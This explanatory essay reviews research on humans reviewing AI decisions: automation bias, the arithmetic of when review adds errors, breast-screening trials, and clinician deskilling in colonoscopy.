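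Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group. Every doctor saw labels attributed to AI, so the experiments can't show whether doctors would have trusted a human specialist's labels less. The doctors also knew nothing about the disease, which was fictitious, and had no warning that the classification might be faulty. Following it at first was therefore reasonable, and the researchers accept that some of the deference may have been sensible. These conditions are a weaker excuse for the final ratings, because the doctors had seen 60 outcomes by then.

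*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites several healthcare studies in which incorrect AI suggestions led people into mistakes. In one of them, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions.

Their third experiment included a comparison with unaided people, which the drug experiments lacked. They asked 243 people to classify images of invented tissue samples, either alone or with an AI that repeatedly made the same type of error. The people who had the AI's help made more errors than those who worked alone. A warning that the AI could be wrong helped somewhat but did not eliminate the difference.

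### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

An unsure reviewer can also decline to decide, for instance by sending a file to a specialist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

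In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could choose to consult an AI declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. With no money at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

People with AI gave more answers, but most of those answers were wrong. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, again with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In one of these experiments, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was about 30 without AI and 76 with it.

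Marcoccia and colleagues built the test so that the AI would fail, so these figures don't measure how AI affects accuracy in general. They chose details too minor to have been written about much online and used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got the questions wrong almost every time. They say they picked it because it was easy to embed in their survey, and that they needed systematically unreliable advice. If the AI had often been right, nobody could have told whether people who followed it were being careless or sensible. Three stronger models they tried all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

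Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the collapse in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but the participants who used it may still have had good reason to trust it. They had no way of knowing that the questions had been chosen to defeat the AI, and they got no feedback. Those who had often got good answers from chatbots might reasonably have expected another. It is harder to defend how much their confidence rose, or that some gave up correct answers. They knew as much about films as the participants without AI, so some must have dropped a correct answer they had, or could have reached, for a wrong one.

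Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In some versions, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first experiment with these payments, people with AI consulted it for 4.9 of the six questions rather than 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, but they still declined only 2% of the questions. Based on the average results, a person with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and a person without it about 8 cents. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI declined 7% or 8% of the questions, still far below the 39% to 41% among people without it.

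### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people reason with an AI, varying whether its answers were right. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own reasoning. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem.

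The three experiments used seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. Participants could ask OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

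The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat for only about half the puzzles, but when it gave them wrong advice, they followed it 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people whose chatbot was wrong more often were not reliably less confident.

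The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people who followed its wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. That answer was the one that most tempts people anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. A fairer measure is the drop in accuracy between working alone and having a faulty chatbot available, which was 14 points. People opened the chat only about half the time, so the drop for those who used it was probably nearer 27 points, assuming an unopened chat window made no difference.

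On average across the two results, people with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. People can therefore rely too much on an AI and still benefit from having it, and looking only at the mistakes they accept would miss that benefit.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether time pressure, or rewards combined with feedback, would change the result. In an experiment with 485 people, they gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% without AI and also lowered it with AI, but they found no reliable evidence that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. In a second experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice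 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Even so, they solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, while people with the same rewards and feedback but no chatbot solved 64%.

The findings come from seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Few decisions about care or credit resemble those puzzles, and a manager can usually ask for more facts. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people, and they might still be.

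### The extra work of disagreeing

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to ordinary office work in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 people tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, along with figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. Participants had to accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Some participants also had to type in the correct value for each figure they flagged.

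Requiring people to type a correction led them to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. Beck and colleagues had expected this, because survey respondents are known to pick answers that spare them follow-up questions. The 2025 preprint of *Bias in the Loop* takes the idea from research on people who check others' coding of survey responses, who also tend to save effort by accepting the existing codes.

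Many organisations build the same imbalance into their software. If the insurer's doctor can agree with the recommendation in one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree, he will be more likely to agree. The insurer may have good reasons for wanting the paragraph, such as keeping a record of why he overruled the AI. But some mistakes will go uncaught as a result, unless he has to write a paragraph either way.

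Participants' attitudes to AI and automation, which they reported a week before the task, mattered more than age, sex or other demographic differences. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people favourable to automation accepted more wrong figures. This is not a strong reason for employers to hire sceptics, because attitudes weren't assigned at random, so sceptics may simply have been more careful people, and because suspicion helps most when an AI is often wrong. In the drug experiment, by contrast, neither doctors' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought the classification was predicted whom they treated.

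Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for high accuracy, but it made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. The bonus result seems to conflict with the puzzle experiments, where rewards more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. One likely reason is that the puzzle solvers also learned after every answer whether it was right. In the film experiments, which offered money but no such feedback, there was a small gain.

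Feedback must also show people whether their judgment was right. A puzzle solver who is told an answer is wrong knows they made a mistake. The doctors in the drug experiment got feedback on every patient but learned little, because one patient's recovery doesn't show whether the drug caused it. Most high-stakes decisions resemble the doctors' task. Whether or not the woman with the broken hip falls at home, the outcome won't prove whether the insurer was right to stop paying.

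### People who resist advice

Whether people over-rely on AI depends partly on the situation. Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people tend to give others' advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, when moving halfway would have made them more accurate. People can also turn against an algorithm after seeing it fail, even if it beats humans overall. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats this "algorithm aversion" and automation bias as competing tendencies, and says that the type of task and the level of automation help to indicate which will be stronger.

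Some professionals give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, found that AI predictions did not always improve their performance, whereas information about the patient's context did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent evidence, although both may rest on the same features of the scan. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. They could have matched it by copying its answer, so they must have overruled it too often.

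These results don't refute the studies of teachers and puzzle solvers. A radiologist might ignore the AI in some cases where it is right and follow it in others where it is wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, she could rely on it about as often as she should and still lose accuracy by following it in the wrong cases.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments on public-sector decisions, with between 605 and 1,345 participants in each. Participants overrode the algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, as an overseer should. A simple account of automation bias would not predict this. But participants followed the advice selectively, when it matched ethnic stereotypes, a troubling pattern that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence".

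An overall override rate can hide a reviewer's bias. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly flags 100 people for fraud, and half of them belong to an ethnic group that a caseworker believes is dishonest. She clears 15 of the 50 people from that group and 45 of the 50 others. She has caught 60% of the software's mistakes, which would compare well with most of the reviewers in these experiments. But 70% of the wrongly flagged people from the stereotyped group remain under suspicion, compared with 10% of the others. Her review introduced this difference, because the software had wrongly flagged the same number of people from each group.

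### From planted errors to real work

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most deployers would tolerate. The chatbot with hidden instructions gave wrong answers about half the time, and the film model was nearly always wrong. People should often reject advice from an AI that unreliable, but they will usually be right to accept advice from the AI they use at work. This difference changes what a reviewer can do.

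Suppose the insurer's AI is right in 98% of cases and its doctor, judging alone, is right in 90%. Suppose also that each case has only two possible answers and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 84% of the time. A doctor with no other information will be right most often if he always defers to the AI, but then he corrects none of its mistakes, however conscientious he is.

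To catch any of the AI's mistakes, a reviewer needs to know something the AI doesn't. Doctors are more likely to have such knowledge in real work than in a laboratory experiment with an invented disease and an invented drug, because they can examine the patient, read her history or call the nurse. The radiologists in the 2020s experiment benefited from this kind of context. But a reviewer who has the decisive fact may still not use it. The Greek teachers had a checklist that gave the right mark, and much of the error still remained.

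Rare errors also make reviewers harder to study. If the AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 files and the doctor catches ten, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The insurer would also know about the 20 mistakes only if somebody had found them another way. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. They might do so more, because they have good reason to trust it, although there would then be fewer wrong answers.

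The sizes of these effects are the least useful part for a deployer. The fall from 27% to 9% depends on questions chosen to make an AI fail, and the 22% figure depends on one exercise with one wrong mark. The finding that wrong advice can make people less accurate than no advice is much safer to apply elsewhere, because it appeared with different tasks and different kinds of AI error. Beck and colleagues' result on effort probably also applies elsewhere, since their participants did a job that companies give to staff and the only change was one extra step in a form. The finding that teachers defer more to a harsh AI needs to be replicated in other professions before anyone designs an insurance process around it.

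Accountability is the hardest difference to judge. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that having to answer to other people reduces automation bias, and it mentions judges as an example of experts under public scrutiny. Almost nobody in these experiments had to justify a decision to the person it affected, as a family doctor must when she will see the patient again next month. The insurer's doctor may never meet the patient. If the only person who questions his decisions is a manager asking why he overruled the software, accountability could make him defer to it more.

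## When does adding a human reviewer make decisions worse?

A reviewer who catches some of an AI's mistakes can still increase the total number of mistakes, because she will also overturn some correct answers. Whether review helps depends on how often she does each and how often the AI is wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and o the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. If each case has only two possible answers, review reduces errors only when

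e × c > (1 − e) × o

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 3% of them wrong. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 30% of the errors and overturns only 1% of the 9,700 correct answers. She removes 90 errors but adds 97, so the insurer pays for 10,000 reviews and ends up with 307 errors instead of 300.

If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, the same doctor would remove 300 errors and add 90. The table shows how her usefulness changes with the AI's accuracy while her skill stays the same.

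| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Removed | Added | Errors after review | Correct answers per wrong overturn needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 | 30 |
| 3% | 300 | 90 | 97 | 307 | 108 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 | 330 |

A more accurate AI therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With the system that has a 10% error rate, the doctor can overturn up to one in 30 correct answers before she does more harm than good. With the 1% system, the limit is one in 330. If an insurer upgrades its software but keeps the same review process, the review may go from useful to harmful even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

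Put more simply, a reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the 3% example, the doctor overrides 187 decisions, and about 90 of those overrides (48%) are right. An insurer could estimate that percentage by having independent experts decide a sample of the overridden cases from scratch. It would need to look for the errors she missed only if it also wanted to know how many remained.

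Counting errors treats them all as equally important. Suppose that the 10,000 decisions are all refusals of care, that a wrong refusal does $8,000 of harm, and that a wrong payment costs $400. The doctor's 90 corrections then prevent $720,000 of harm, while her 97 mistakes cost $38,800. Even at $15 each, her reviews are well worth paying for, although they increase the number of errors.

Human reviewers can introduce many more errors than they correct. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online could judge whether tutors had praised pupils effectively. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, suggested an answer for each case, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 80% of the time. Trained tutors who saw the suggestion without an explanation got 70% right. Their averages imply that they caught about 34% of the AI's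 errors but overturned about 21% of its correct answers, which raised the error rate from 20% to 30%.

The people recruited online caught about 25% of the errors, fewer than the tutors did, but overturned only about 13% of the correct answers. They scored 74%, and the difference between the two groups' scores could be due to chance. Without AI, the two groups did about equally well, so the tutors' training gave them no visible advantage on this task, but the tutors were more willing to disagree with the AI.

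### When the AI is the stronger partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

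The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one research team's experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. When the team used the same design to test how well bird photographs were classified, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

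Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That would explain both results. It also matches the arithmetic, since the weaker reviewer has fewer errors to catch and is worse at spotting them. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the insurer's doctor does. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

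*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments behind these results predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

However, the most recent run of *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that adds new studies automatically, found the loss again in a larger pool of 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. The margins of error overlap with the earlier ones, so this isn't good evidence that combinations have got worse, but the loss is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the first 106 experiments.

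*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic conclusion comes from paying too little attention to how people learn. If so, the losses would occur partly because people had not yet learned when to follow the AI, and better training might reverse them.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* shows how a skilled person can fail to benefit from a good AI system even without ignoring it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions being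 assessed have no definitive test.

The AI, a 2019 model given only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner using a formula in which each source of evidence has a weight:

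final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from own reading

Log-odds are a way of writing probabilities so that separate pieces of evidence add up. In the best-fitting log-odds model, the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. An ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1, counting as the AI's evidence only what it adds to their own reading. Giving the AI's evidence too little weight is called automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

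Neglecting the AI's score would, on its own, have wasted some of its value but could not have made radiologists less accurate. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the score as independent evidence when it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a radiologist sees an obvious shadow and thinks disease is likely, and the AI puts the probability at 40%. That is low for an X-ray with such a shadow, so it should make her less sure. But if she compares it with the 20% that most patients score, it looks high and makes her more sure. In about 22% of readings, the right and wrong ways of using the score would move a radiologist's estimate in opposite directions, and in those readings the AI made radiologists less accurate.

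Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that disease was absent and got worse when it was uncertain, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate, and few to a radiologist who does. This conclusion assumes that radiologists will keep making mistakes when they combine the AI's estimate with their own information. The researchers found that if radiologists combined the two correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

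Fact-checkers who overruled a confident AI may need a different remedy. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that they did so mainly because they overestimated the value of their own information. Telling them how accurate the AI was would not correct that.

### Teams that checked published research

People are still needed. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science paper, look for errors in its code or data, and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some were AI-led, meaning that members could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to work through ChatGPT.

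| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Removing people from the work did far more damage than giving them an AI. The small difference in reproduction rates between the human-only and AI-assisted teams could be due to chance, as could the differences in minor errors. The difference in major errors between those two groups is statistically significant, and it is worrying because major errors are those that could change a paper's conclusions.

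The human-only teams' advantage in finding major errors is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks. Human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than every other group, so the advantage may not hold generally. Brodeur and colleagues also found no significant difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams in the share of known errors they missed, which averaged about 85% across teams.

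The teams used ChatGPT models from 2024, so the 37% is weak evidence of what current models can do. Brodeur and colleagues describe it as probably a lower bound, because a purpose-built system could have used better prompts and tried several approaches at once. If a newer model reproduced 97% of papers, the value of adding a human reviewer would depend on whether that person could find the remaining 3% without introducing errors into the rest.

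### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish breast screening is the best example of a human-AI combination that worked. In standard European practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard practice or AI-supported screening. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

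Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. In interim results, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

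The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

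The better detection rate also warrants some caution. In raw counts, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Later screening might have found some of the extra cancers, and others might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up should show how many women benefited.

The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show that the radiologists improved on the AI's decisions. Other evidence suggests that they probably did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of AI reading mammograms by itself and found that the AI correctly cleared 92.4% of women without cancer. At that rate, about 760 of every 10,000 healthy women would face further tests, compared with about 150 in the Swedish trial. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different systems and settings.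 If it is even roughly right, though, radiologists have hundreds of false alarms to remove, which makes their review more likely to help.

The arrangement also concentrated second readings on the mammograms most likely to show cancer, rather than asking one tired person to approve everything. Denmark had similar results when it introduced AI. Screening there found one more cancer per 1,000 women while radiologists' reading workload fell by a third, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

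People and AI can also help each other without reviewing each other's work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and AI tended to make different errors, which cancelled out.

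### Why refusing AI can be irresponsible

An organisation that refuses to use AI rarely has to count the mistakes it makes without it. Suppose the insurer's doctors, deciding the 10,000 cases alone, would make 800 errors (8%), compared with 300 for the AI alone and 307 for the AI with a reviewer. If the insurer rejects the system out of caution, about 500 more people get a wrong decision. Nobody can tell which people the software would have treated correctly, but their losses are as real as those caused by its errors.

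If a hospital knows of an affordable test that misses fewer cancers than its current method and does no extra harm, it owes its patients a reason for not using it, even if the test is imperfect. If the Swedish detection rates held elsewhere, screening a million women with AI would find about 1,400 more cancers at that screening than screening them without it.

The argument against requiring expert review is strongest where experts are scarce. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a growing shortage of radiologists to read mammograms, especially in poorer places. Patients at a clinic with no radiologist may wait months for a reading or never get one, and requiring expert review may deny them an AI reading as well.

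This supports using AI much more strongly than it supports removing the reviewer. In the invented example, adopting the AI prevents 500 errors, and then removing the reviewer prevents seven more. An organisation that is unsure about the reviewer can keep her and still get nearly all the benefit, if it can afford her and the delay from her review does no serious harm.

The argument also holds only if the AI is better in the place that would use it. Ciurescu and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.89 for AI reading mammograms alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but estimated that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that a screening programme must test a system on its own patients before using it. A hospital can therefore responsibly wait for a local test, but waiting for years without running one is harder to defend.

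### Who bears the errors

An AI can make fewer errors overall but more errors for some patients. Suppose 500 of the insurer's 10,000 patients have a rare condition. The doctors alone would get 40 of those cases wrong, the same 8% as for everyone else. The AI, which has seen few such patients, would get 100 wrong. It would make only 200 errors among the other 9,500 patients, so its total would still be 300, and the insurer could truthfully report that errors had fallen by more than half.

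Those 500 patients have a fair complaint, since they bear extra risk so that others can bear less. Nobody can check whether the Swedish trial has a version of this problem across racial or ethnic groups. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says the trial didn't include data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show how well the AI works in diverse populations.

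Human decisions deserve the same scrutiny, because caseworkers and doctors also treat some groups worse than others. If an AI makes more errors for one group, that is more a reason to change who decides which cases than to abandon the system. If the doctor who catches 30% of the AI's errors reviews only the 500 patients with the rare condition, she removes 30 errors and adds four. Among the other 9,500, she would remove 60 and add 93. Reviewing everyone leaves 307 errors, while reviewing only the 500 leaves 274. If doctors decided those 500 cases without the AI, the total would fall to 240. The insurer can target that group in either way only if it has measured the AI's errors for the group separately.

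### What an error count leaves out

Review has purposes besides accuracy. The formula treats each file as complete, but the woman with the broken hip may know something that her file leaves out. If she can tell a doctor that she still can't stand, and the doctor can reopen the decision, she has a way to contest it. A doctor can also explain the decision and be held accountable for it.

These purposes don't always require someone to approve each decision beforehand. Doctors who hear objections afterwards can look at new evidence and spend their time on people who have a reason to dispute the result, but they won't hear from patients who are too ill to object.

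Accountability may justify a reviewer who adds a few errors. Seven more wrong decisions in 10,000 could be acceptable if every patient gains someone who must explain the decision and can reverse it. But the insurer should know that it is accepting those extra errors, and the patients should actually get a reviewer with that duty and power. If the doctor signs every letter but can't change any of them, patients are subject to the extra errors and still have nobody to argue with.

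## How does oversight weaken as AI does more of the work?

A doctor who catches 30% of an AI's errors today may catch a smaller share in five years, although calculations of how many errors review will catch assume that the rate stays constant. Her catch rate can fall as the AI takes over more of the work, because she gets less practice making the decisions herself and has more files to check. If the AI acts as well as advises, she may also not know what happened in a case before it reached her. An insurer needs to tell these causes apart, because hiring more doctors gives each of them more time but no more practice.

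### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi restate it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an operator's skills and awareness fade as the automated system becomes more capable, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Suppose the insurer's doctor reviews 40 files a day and catches 30% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she sees four errors a day and catches about one of them. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%, she catches about one every eight working days. The upgrade is good for patients, but it removes most of the examples she could use to learn what the AI's mistakes look like. She has also stopped estimating discharge dates herself, because the software does that before she opens the file.

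The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become less able to notice what a draft has left out. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) worries that if AI handles the routine parts of examining bone marrow for signs of blood cancer, pathologists will see less of the full range of cells and may get worse at recognising when the AI has misread a cell.

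Both are arguments without data. Skills plausibly fade without use, but an organisation needs to know how fast and how far. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians who are used to AI perform worse without it, and found only one study.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine now does the work that exercised it. The doctors' performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

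In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average.

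The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards with it switched off. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused all of it, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

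The result matters for oversight even though the AI was switched off, because a doctor can catch a growth the AI misses only if she searches the bowel as carefully as she would without it.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier, more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

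The patients in the two periods may also have differed. The second period included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences probably remain. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. Doctors with more patients to see might have hurried this step.

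One of the study's secondary results makes the main one harder to interpret. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it in the first period. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the doctors may have become less attentive in all their examinations, or the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients did have fewer adenomas, that would explain some of the 6-point fall, and AI would not be the cause of that part.

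Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit found in earlier trials of AI may have come from doctors doing worse on the days without it. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

Three months is also a short time for someone with 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that the doctors may instead have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A changed habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, because doctors could start checking the corners of the image again without having to be retrained to recognise flat adenomas.

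### What happened when doctors gave the AI up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any loss of skill persists. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

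| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while using the AI. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from where it had started.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would not have stopped.

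The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a modest, lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI didn't help these doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Among the less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group also had an average of about a year and a half more experience by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

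Some reporting overstates this evidence. In June 2026, a Scientific American headline described the early results on AI and skills as "not good". The article cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but the survey didn't measure whether they had lost any. The colonoscopy studies support a narrower conclusion, that doctors may search less carefully without AI during a period when they often have it.

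### Skills that people never acquire

A before-and-after study can only detect the loss of a skill people once had. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, which describes a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, distinguishes clinicians who lose a skill from the "never-skilled", who never develop it. It also describes the "mis-skilled", who learn the AI's errors as correct practice.

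BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) explains how a trainee could end up never-skilled. In a study of more than 42 million US emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients had a heart attack or a closely related condition. A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain must first think of several possible causes and decide which to pursue. If AI always lists the causes, the trainee compares them but never practises thinking of them herself. Later, when she reviews an AI's list, she may be able to judge the causes on it but not notice that the right one is missing.

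In a 2026 Anthropic experiment on software work, workers who fully delegated tasks to AI got faster but learned less, according to ThePrint. That finding concerns people who handed over the whole task, and someone who asks an AI to explain a piece of code may well learn from it.

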